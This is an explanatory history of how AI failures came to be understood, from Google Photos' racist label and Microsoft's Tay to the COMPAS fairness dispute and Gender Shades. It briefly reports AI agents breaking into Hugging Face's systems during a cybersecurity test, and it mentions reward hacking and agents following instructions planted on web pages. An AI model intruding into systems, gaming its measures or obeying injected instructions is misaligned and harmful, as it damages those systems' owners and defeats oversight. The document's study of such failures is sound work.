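# How the Meaning of AI Failure Changed from Embarrassing Mistakes to Harm by Autonomous Agents, 2015–2026

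## What counts as an AI failure, and who keeps the record

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system does something that its makers, its users or the public judge it should not have done. In 2015 the app Google Photos labeled a picture of two Black people "gorillas". In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (programs that take a series of actions toward a goal with little human involvement) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. People called both events failures, but they may not have meant the same thing by the word, since the photo app got a simple task wrong while the agents did something that takes a good deal of skill.

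### Four senses of failure

People who say an AI system failed may mean any of four things. The system may not work as advertised. It may cause harm. It may break a rule or instruction, such as a law, a company policy or a user's direct order. Or it may pursue an aim that its developers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. One event can fit all four descriptions but often fits only some.

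In a hypothetical case, a firm buys software that ranks job applications, and the seller promises that it will predict which applicants the firm's managers would later promote. The seller trained it on ten years of the firm's own promotions, and it predicts promotions well. But the managers promoted few women in those years, so the software puts women near the bottom of the list.

The seller can show that the program works as advertised, but it still harms the women it ranks low. The firm has probably broken employment law, even though the program violated no instruction, because nobody gave it any about women. It is harder to tell whether the program pursued an unintended aim, since the firm wanted good employees and got a way of finding people its old managers would have liked. One observer will call this algorithmic bias, meaning systematic error or disadvantage that affects one group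 more than another, and will want someone to hold the firm to account. Another will call it a badly chosen target and ask the engineers for a better one. They agree on the facts but disagree about the framing, which is the description of a failure that settles what kind of problem it is, who is to blame and what would fix it.

Small changes to this example produce different kinds of failure. If the rankings are no better than random, the program doesn't work. Suppose instead that the firm runs it as an agent and tells it never to contact an applicant's present employer. If the program contacts one anyway and finds an excellent recruit, it has broken an instruction and perhaps hurt nobody. If the firm grades it on how fast vacancies close, it may learn to favour people desperate enough to take any offer. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving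 what the measure was meant to track.

### The official definitions

International standard-setters base their definitions on harm. The most influential definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Its staff reviewed more than 30 existing frameworks and laws before drafting them. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The more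 severe categories are the serious incident, which covers deaths, and the AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The accompanying notes define these terms broadly. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, deliberate misuse counts as use, and financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property. The notes, written two years before the Hugging Face break-in, also list interactions between "agentic AI systems" as a possible source of incidents. Under these definitions, the biased hiring program has caused an incident. The program that found a good recruit but did not follow its instructions has produced a hazard at most, because breaking an instruction is not in itself a harm.

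Record-keepers differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The OECD classifies it as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, counts it as an incident if something outside the system prevented the harm. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, which counts as an incident. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not count, because its safeguard worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

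### Who keeps the record

Before 2020, records of AI failures were scattered across lists that individuals kept in shared documents and on the code-hosting site GitHub. McGregor (2021) introduced the AI Incident Database to replace them in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies repeat each other's mistakes when they have no shared record of them. McGregor took aviation as the model, because deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly thanks to the industry's practice of recording and studying its accidents, in McGregor's view. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies, sponsored the project.

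Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually a news story. An editor then checks that it describes a specific event, that the harm would probably have been avoided or substantially different without the AI system, and that the harm was more than ordinary inconvenience. All reports of one event share an incident number. Incident 3, for example, covers the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner and had 18 reports by the time of McGregor's paper.

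The comparison with aviation is limited because air accident investigators have flight logs and the power to examine the wreckage, while the database's editors work mainly from what others have published. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm and does not judge whether each one is true.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a broader scope, accepting controversies as well as incidents. It grew from a list that Charlie Pownall, a specialist in reputation management, started, and AIAAIC describes it as an independent, public interest initiative. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) reported that the repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports.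 The repository's definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), requires that the event "becomes public", so under that wording a failure that a company keeps secret does not count.

The OECD runs its own monitor, which uses software to do most of the reading. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the most common classification. If two out of three articles about an incident read like accounts of a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard, so the wording of press coverage can determine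 the official category.

### What the record cannot show

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes all three collections as built from publicly available news reporting, so they reflect what the news tends to cover. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations or in routine administration. They also warn against treating counts of incidents as rates. If reported chatbot incidents doubled in a year when chatbot use tripled, the count would make chatbots look more dangerous even though the rate of reported incidents had fallen.

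Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a system, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Every account in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child.

Even well-reported harm can be hard to divide into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions, or when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or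 as one for every family, and any chart of incidents per year depends on such choices. Chatbots make counting harder still. Hallucination, in which a model generates false content and presents it as fact, can affect thousands of a popular chatbot's users in much the same way, and hardly any of those cases will be reported in a newspaper.

News reports also seldom explain why a system acted as it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators of an agent's behaviour need its activity logs, details of the tools it could use, and its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Developers hold this material and often have reasons to keep it private. Without it, an outsider may not be able to tell whether an agent misread a request, ran into faulty software, or followed malicious instructions that an attacker had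 planted on a web page, and so may not know who is to blame.

The AI Incident Database deliberately excludes errors that stay inside testing, though there can be exceptions. It records a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack as an "issue", roughly its equivalent of a hazard. Misbehaviour that researchers provoke on purpose, which might be called an elicited failure, will therefore usually not appear among the incidents, however much attention it gets.

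### Systems that simply do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues made the best-known argument about failure based on these records in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that much of the harm from AI comes from products that don't work, though critics as well as sellers tend to assume they do. They started with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC Repository and kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was supposedly AI or data-driven and its own failure had caused the reported harm. They then sorted these cases by what had gone wrong.

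Some systems attempt the impossible, such as software meant to detect criminality from a person's face. Others are badly engineered. Idaho built a formula to set disabled people's Medicaid assistance after discarding two-thirds of its records because of errors and data that made no sense. Some systems fail only in use. Google's search engine returned advice on what *not* to do during a seizure when asked what to do. Some sellers also misdescribe their products. Even unremarkable technology can do people serious harm. Michigan's unemployment system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as fraud, and one of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later.

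The argument applies to the hiring program. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule, under which no protected group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the rate for the most successful group, and rarely mention whether the tool predicts anything. A program that picked applicants at random would be useless, but it would tend to pass such an audit because it would be fair in this narrow sense. Calling a hiring tool broken also opens legal routes that a charge of bias may not, such as consumer protection and warranty law. Product liability is a less certain route. Raji and colleagues note that, as of 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict.

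Raji and colleagues selected the 283 cases because the technology had failed, so the sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all AI harm comes from broken products. It does show that such cases are numerous and varied. The researchers also acknowledge that "working" is hard to define. A product might meet its seller's claims and still not solve the buyer's problem, and if failure means disappointing anyone with a stake in the system, the word covers every ethical complaint about AI. In 2022 they called the fear of losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. That objection no longer applies to agents that can break into a company's computers.

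### Two research communities and a disputed border

That passage was aimed at another group of researchers. Raji and colleagues published at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the main conference for AI ethics research, which studies harms to people and groups such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. AI safety research, in its usual narrower sense, tries to prevent misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described the safety field as still new, with workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own, and as driven by worry that AI could come to endanger society at large.

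Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against having two separate fields. They propose that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is safety research, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They think many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked, but in practice often reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out philosophical work and many proposals for governing AI.

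Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a technical reason and a practical one for treating present harms as safety problems. The technical reason is that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so separating the two problems hides their common cause. The practical reason is that if only future catastrophes count as safety, research on present harms automatically loses priority, and governments seeking advice don't hear from the people who understand those harms. They want AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams.

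One objection is that a merged field would pay less attention to catastrophic risks. They reply that work on these risks would lose its default priority but keep priority wherever it did the most to reduce harm. This is reasonable up to a point, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. They imagine a broad field that ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent, and such a field would of course prevent more harm than one working under restrictions. They leave open the empirical question of whether a real merged field, with its own fashions and funders, would rank projects that way. They also concede that some of AI ethics lies outside their definition. For example, the owner of a hiring program may owe a rejected applicant an explanation even if giving one prevents no future harm.

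The border matters to the history of AI failure because the name given to a failure influences which community feels responsible for it. Four questions help trace this in a particular case. What happened, as far as logs, court files and first-hand accounts can establish? Who called it a failure, and in which of the four senses? Whom did they blame: the developer, the company that deployed the system, the person using it, or the system itself? And which line of research took it up? If a rejected applicant with a lawyer was the first to object to the hiring program, fairness researchers would probably take up the case. Misalignment researchers might take it up instead if an engineer first noticed the badly chosen target, even though the program and its rankings would be the same.

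## Google Photos and Tay: failures treated as embarrassments, 2015–2016

In May 2015 Google released Photos, an app that sorts a user's pictures into albums according to what they show. On Sunday 28 June Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, saw that the app had correctly identified his brother's graduation but had put a series of pictures of him and a friend, both Black, in an album called "Gorillas", as he recalled in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Its other albums, labeled airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, were correct, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

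Alciné wrote, "My friend's not a gorilla." About two hours later Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, asked permission to examine Alciné's account data, and after another couple of hours he said a fix was on its way. The first fix did not work, according to a USA Today report in the AI Incident Database, but WNYC reported that Google resolved the complaint within 14 hours. A spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry," according to BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Zunger promised longer-term work on the words the app should be careful about in photos of people and on its recognition of dark-skinned faces.

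### How a classifier assigns a label

The software behind the albums was an image classifier, a program that matches pictures to a fixed list of labels. Engineers train it on a very large number of labeled pictures. For each picture, the program computes a score for every label on the list, and whenever the right label scores too low, the training procedure adjusts the program slightly to raise that score. The trained classifier scores new pictures in the same way. The scores work as degrees of confidence, and the app uses a label only if its score is high enough. According to WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2026), pictures that are still in the current app seem to vanish from searches because their scores are too low for the app to show them.

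Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015) reported that after the fix, the app no longer identified the two friends in Alciné's pictures as gorillas, but it didn't identify them as people either. Something like the following seems to have happened. Suppose the classifier gives a photo of two people a score of 0.7 for "gorilla" and 0.2 for "person", and the app shows any label that scores above 0.5. Engineers can quickly stop the app from showing "gorilla", but the scores don't change, so the photo ends up with no label.

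To correct the error, engineers would have to change the classifier's scores. They might collect many more pictures of dark-skinned people in different light and from different angles, retrain the classifier, and check whether it still mistook people for animals and whether it did so more often for one group than another. This takes longer than blocking a word and may never eliminate the errors.

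### The missing gorillas

Google blocked the word "gorilla" in Google Photos in 2015. Wired discovered this in 2018 by running 40,000 images containing animals through the app, according to a New York magazine article in the AI Incident Database. DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it* reported that a Google spokesperson confirmed the block to Wired and said the company had more recently blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" as well. The spokesperson added that image labelling was "nowhere near perfect".

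Five years later, the New York Times tested Google Photos again with 44 images. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo app had the same gap. It returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Google said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

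An Apple customer had already described the gap in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on the company's support forum. The customer complained that a search for "monkey" found nothing, while a search for "animals" brought up all the monkeys. One complaint doesn't prove much, but this is what a user would see if Apple had blocked the word while the phone could still recognise monkeys as animals.

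Google's decision to block the label can be defended if the company could not eliminate the mistake. Few people need an app to find photos of apes, and labeling a Black person as one is a vile insult. Even a much better classifier that made the mistake only once in ten million photos of people would make it a hundred times in a billion. But the block also hid any progress, because the app would have behaved the same way in the tests of 2018 and 2023 whether or not Google's newer classifiers still confused Black people with apes.

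Blocking a few words also doesn't prevent similar errors under other labels. In 2021 Facebook showed people who had watched a video of Black men the prompt "Keep seeing videos about Primates?" (Michigan Public, 2021). The German watchdog AlgorithmWatch tested cartoon characters on Google Vision, an online labelling service. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that in most cases a dark overlay on a character's skin was enough for the service to label it as an animal instead of a human. Cartoons are an odd test of software built for photographs, but the labels included "Mammal", which a ban on "gorilla" would not block.

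### A chatbot that learned from strangers

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. Tay wrote in the style of a good-natured young American woman, and its replies were supposed to be amusing. Microsoft described it as research into conversation. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what* quotes Tay's website as saying "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

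Learning from users in public also made Tay vulnerable, because anyone could write to it, including people who wanted to sabotage it. Google, by contrast, had been able to choose the pictures it trained its classifier on. Within hours Tay was repeating users' abuse and then producing racially and politically charged remarks of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Some of what it repeated was sexist and anti-Semitic. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day of the launch.

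Microsoft's explanation changed slightly over the next day. On Thursday a spokesperson told eWeek that the tweets came from "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and said that they did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay. Lee went further than the spokesperson by admitting to a "critical oversight", which TechRadar quoted in its headline, *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*. He still attributed the malice to users, though, and promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could "better anticipate malicious intent". On 30 March Microsoft accidentally released Tay again while testing it, and the bot tweeted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's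 *Tay (chatbot)*.

Commentators disagreed over whether the failure was Microsoft's or that of the society Tay learned from. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* describes how several of them compared Tay with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft released in China in 2014. Millions of young people there wrote to XiaoIce, often about heartbreak or a lost job, and some press coverage called it the "nicer" of the two. The comparison can't isolate the effect of Twitter's users, because the two bots worked in different languages and under different rules about public speech. Even if those users were a bad influence, Microsoft had chosen to have Tay learn from them.

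### An immature product and malicious users

Zunger blamed the state of the technology, calling the error "ordinary machine learning trouble" in tweets collected in PetaPixel's *Google Apologizes After Photos App Autotags Black People as 'Gorillas'* (2015). The "history of racism" made it particularly bad, Zunger wrote, whereas tagging white people as lemurs "wouldn't have been a big deal". In another tweet, reprinted in Rao's *ICYMI* (2015), Zunger said that the app had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals, and that "machine learning is hard".

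Alciné blamed the error on a choice by Google. "This is how you determine someone's target market," he wrote, which PetaPixel took to mean that Google had not tested the app on many Black people before releasing it. He asked the BBC what kinds of images and people Google had used to train the software, and doubted that the company's promises to recruit more people of colour would produce results. Zunger's own defence gives Alciné's view some support. If the app had recently stopped confusing white faces with dogs and seals, somebody had presumably noticed and fixed that error, which leaves unexplained why nobody had caught the one Alciné found.

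Microsoft could not blame immature technology in quite the same way, because Tay had done much of what its makers wanted. Rotner, Hodge and Danley of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, later observed that the bot "met its learning objective". In *AI Fails* (2020), they use Tay as an example of a system left to run without enough human involvement. In terms of the four senses of failure, both systems caused hurt, but Tay had worked roughly as advertised and Photos had not.

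Both companies apologised quickly. Google blamed immature technology, which should improve with time, and Microsoft blamed malicious users, whom a company can try to keep out. Neither explanation required asking why the company had released the product when it did or who had tested it. In 2023, Microsoft had to explain another misbehaving chatbot, Bing's.

### Who found it funny

The technology press wrote lightly about AI's mistakes in 2015 and 2016. Mashable's *Google Photos identified two black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) said that image recognition sometimes gets things "comically wrong, and sometimes offensively so". Refinery29 wrote that the app had "a lot of kinks" to work out. TechRadar recalled a "lovely game" of Would You Rather with Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, before describing its racist tirade. Fortune's headline was "Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile, Until it Turned into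 a Racist" (Ingram, 2016).

Others saw mainly a problem for the company. Android Authority's *Google apologizes for tagging black people as gorillas in Photos app* (2015) speculated that it must have been "the most embarrassing day in a long time" for Google's social media team. Even four years after Tay, Rotner and colleagues did not mention the people the bot had insulted and described the consequences as work for Microsoft's staff, who had to modify it and deal with the "public fallout".

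Alciné took the label as a slur. He told WNYC that people had long used the word to describe Black people, and connected it to slavery, when traders and owners judged people as they judged cattle. "Of all terms, of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up," he said. Rao, writing for the racial-justice publication Colorlines, suggested that Google's programmers were either playing a "sick joke" or did not know that code could express latent racism. Zunger told Alciné that it was "100% not OK".

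The AI Incident Database's record of the case, *Incident 16*, includes 17 news reports from 2015, which give a rough idea of the wider coverage. Four of the headlines contain the word "racist" or "racial", five report an apology, and none contains the word "bias". The editors did not choose these articles as a representative sample, but they show that many journalists recognised a racial insult at the time. "Embarrassment" describes how the companies experienced these failures and how some reporters covered them, but it describes the harm poorly.

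Some people also saw the label as part of a pattern of racist software errors from the start. Within days, Splinter published *Google Photos identified black people as 'gorillas,' but racist software isn't new*. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had tagged Black people as "apes" that May, and in 2010 Nikon had faced complaints about a camera that displayed false blink warnings when it photographed Asian people. The number of people who held this view changed later, as did how much they thought it explained.

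### How a blunder became an example of bias

Google had explained the Photos label as a teething problem. A year later, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, used it to argue that ordinary machine learning could worsen inequality at work and in the courts. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in The New York Times in June 2016, she argued that worry about superintelligent machines was a distraction from discrimination that engineers were already building into software. In a passage that MediaPost reprinted, she called the label "a small example from last year" and granted that it was unintentional.

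Wired's test gave critics a stronger example, because it showed that Google had apologised for the error and then hidden it instead of correcting it, which looked like a policy. Gizmodo Australia complained that Silicon Valley "fixes the source of the outrage" and leaves the system alone, and pointed readers to academics in a new field that some called "fairness in machine learning". The Markup, a publication that investigates technology companies, compared the label with Safiya Noble's 2012 finding that a Google search for "Black girls" led to pornography. Those results also disappeared quietly after Noble's article. Kayser-Bril went furthest, arguing that such labels are not a bug that anyone can fix, because they continue "over two centuries of institutional racism".

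Almost none of this required new facts about what the app did in June 2015. The same screenshot supported both Zunger's account of a hard technical problem and Kayser-Bril's account of institutional racism. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a classifier can be immature and also fail one group more than others. But one screenshot cannot show how often the app failed each group. That required measuring error rates by race and sex, as researchers soon did with other systems.

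Some retellings state the cause with more certainty than the evidence allows. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an exhibit text, blames biased and incomplete training data that taught the system to treat skin tone as a sign of species. That may well be right, and PetaPixel reports that Google itself attributed the error to too few photos of Black people in its training data. But Kayser-Bril lists other possibilities, including racist tagging by the people who labelled the images, and notes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. Details of the story have also changed in retelling. ACLU's *Google This* (2021), an introduction to a podcast interview with Noble, asks listeners to imagine searching Google for "gorilla" and seeing a Black couple. If this refers to Alciné's case, it turns a private album into a public search result and describes two friends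 as a couple, as the BBC had already done in 2015.

An automated classifier at the AI Incident Database now files the 2015 label under "unequal performance across groups". Under an older scheme on the same page, it is a problem of "specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designers' true intentions. The database's editors have also entered Google's remedy, which left primate labels missing, as a separate event, *Incident 587*. That entry lists both minority groups and people who rely on accurate photo searches among those allegedly harmed.

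## COMPAS and Gender Shades: failure as discrimination, 2016–2018

Courts across the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One of the most widely used programs is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe. In May 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Alciné's screenshot showed a single Google Photos mistake, but ProPublica had records on thousands of people, so it could compare COMPAS's error rates by race.

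### What the score predicts and how courts used it

COMPAS rates a defendant from 1 to 10 on the risk of committing another crime, with a separate rating for violent crime. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the program uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare the defendant with people who have similar histories. A score therefore estimates the risk for a group of similar people and can't show which of them will commit another crime.

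Northpointe, later renamed equivant, keeps the formula secret. Most of the 137 items on its questionnaire identify needs and do not affect the risk score, according to the company's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that risk scores informed decisions at every stage of the criminal justice system, beginning with the size of a defendant's bond. Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. A Wisconsin judge used it when sentencing Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

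COMPAS rated Loomis high on all its risk scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in refusing probation, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement. Loomis appealed, partly because the formula behind the scores was secret and he could not check it.

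Wisconsin's supreme court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It reasoned that he could at least check the answers about his criminal history, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it held that a score must never be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. It also required every report that includes COMPAS scores to carry four warnings: the formula is secret, nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and such tools need constant rechecking as populations change. ProPublica's study, published less than two months before the ruling, was one of those the court cited.

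### ProPublica's count

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept only the pretrial scores and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

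Such a prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person rated as higher risk who is not arrested again, and a false negative is a person rated as low risk who is. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23%, or 349 out of 1,488. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

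ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, even after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests.

In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica's reporters found that they had matched almost 4% with the wrong records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious mistake in how they had built the dataset, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding still held.

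### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that the test was racially neutral, and it could cite ProPublica's own numbers. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Statisticians call this similarity in rates predictive parity. It means that a judge can interpret a high rating the same way whatever the defendant's race.

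Other critics of ProPublica tested a related property, calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at the cutoff ProPublica used. So Northpointe was right that equal scores meant roughly equal risk.

ProPublica and Northpointe calculated different error rates for the same defendants. ProPublica started with the defendants who did not reoffend and counted how many COMPAS had rated as higher risk, while Northpointe started with those rated as higher risk and counted how many did not reoffend. ProPublica's rate matters to a defendant who will never reoffend, but a judge reading a defendant's score may care more about Northpointe's.

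### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two numbers are linked by an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

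The equation follows from counting people, so it holds however the program works. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 50% of group A reoffends but only 40% of group B. In both groups, the program misses 35% of the reoffenders (FNR = 0.35), and 60% of the people it rates high risk go on to reoffend (PPV = 0.6).

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
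| Reoffenders rated high risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 542 | 433 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 217 | 173 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the program correctly gives more of its members a high rating. At a PPV of 0.6, every three correct high ratings come with two false ones, so group A has more false positives too. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so those false positives make up a larger share of them. A non-reoffender in group A is about one and a half times as likely to get a high rating as one in group B, although nobody has programmed the software to treat the groups differently.

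In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Because these rates differ, a program with equal positive predictive values for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* reported that four groups of scholars had separately reached this conclusion by the end of 2016.

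"Inevitable" is a little too strong, because the equation requires some inequality in the error rates but doesn't determine how large it is or which error must be unequal. The false positive rates differ by 14 percentage points in the worked example and differed by 21 in Broward. The gap was wider in Broward largely because COMPAS also missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders, and rating fewer people as high risk produces fewer false positives.

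### Is bias a bug?

Programmers usually think of a bug as a defect they can remove without making anything else worse. Jon Kleinberg, a Cornell computer scientist who led one of the four groups, at first hoped for such a fix. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. After working through the data, he concluded that a score could be equally predictive for both races or equally wrong about them, but not both.

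Each available fix has a drawback. Engineers could keep the PPVs equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, but Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would then miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. They could instead let the PPVs differ. When Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both races, 69% of the high-risk ratings for Black defendants were correct, while the figure for white defendants stayed at 59%. One way to do this is to require a higher score before rating a Black defendant high risk. "You would have to treat people differently," Chouldechova told ProPublica. A white defendant rated high risk could then also complain of discrimination if a Black defendant with the same score was not.

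More accurate predictions would reduce the harm but not the ratio between the groups' false positive rates. If the PPV in the worked example rose from 0.6 to 0.9, those rates would fall to about 7% and 5%. Group A's rate would still be one and a half times the other group's, but far fewer people in either group would be wrongly labeled high risk. COMPAS was much less accurate than that. ProPublica found that, given two random defendants, it ranked their risks correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

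Everyone in this argument also measured reoffending by arrests or charges, a problem that no adjustment to the score can solve, because many crimes never lead to either. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and both ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's parity may be misleading.

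Bias of this kind is therefore only partly a technical fault. Engineers can fix bad data and improve weak predictions, but someone then has to decide which group bears which errors. Corbett-Davies and three co-authors (2016) argued in The Washington Post that the technical dispute was at heart an ethical question about what it means for an algorithm to be fair. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist in Chicago, favoured equal error rates because otherwise one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

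The right choice probably depends on what a high score leads to. False positives do serious harm if it leads to jail before trial, so ProPublica's measure deserves a lot of weight there, but they matter much less if it leads to a place on a treatment programme. Chouldechova did not want courts to give up on formulas, because a large body of research finds them more accurate than professional judgement, and judges may be biased too. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

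### Gender Shades

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research ran a test in which the correct answers were much less disputed. They studied programs that label a photographed face male or female. Developers usually measured such programs on standard sets of photos in which most people had light skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one widely used set and 86.2% of another. A program could therefore do badly on dark-skinned faces and still get an excellent overall score.

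They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries where many members were women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker. They then ran the photos through products from Microsoft (Gebru's employer), IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

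| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
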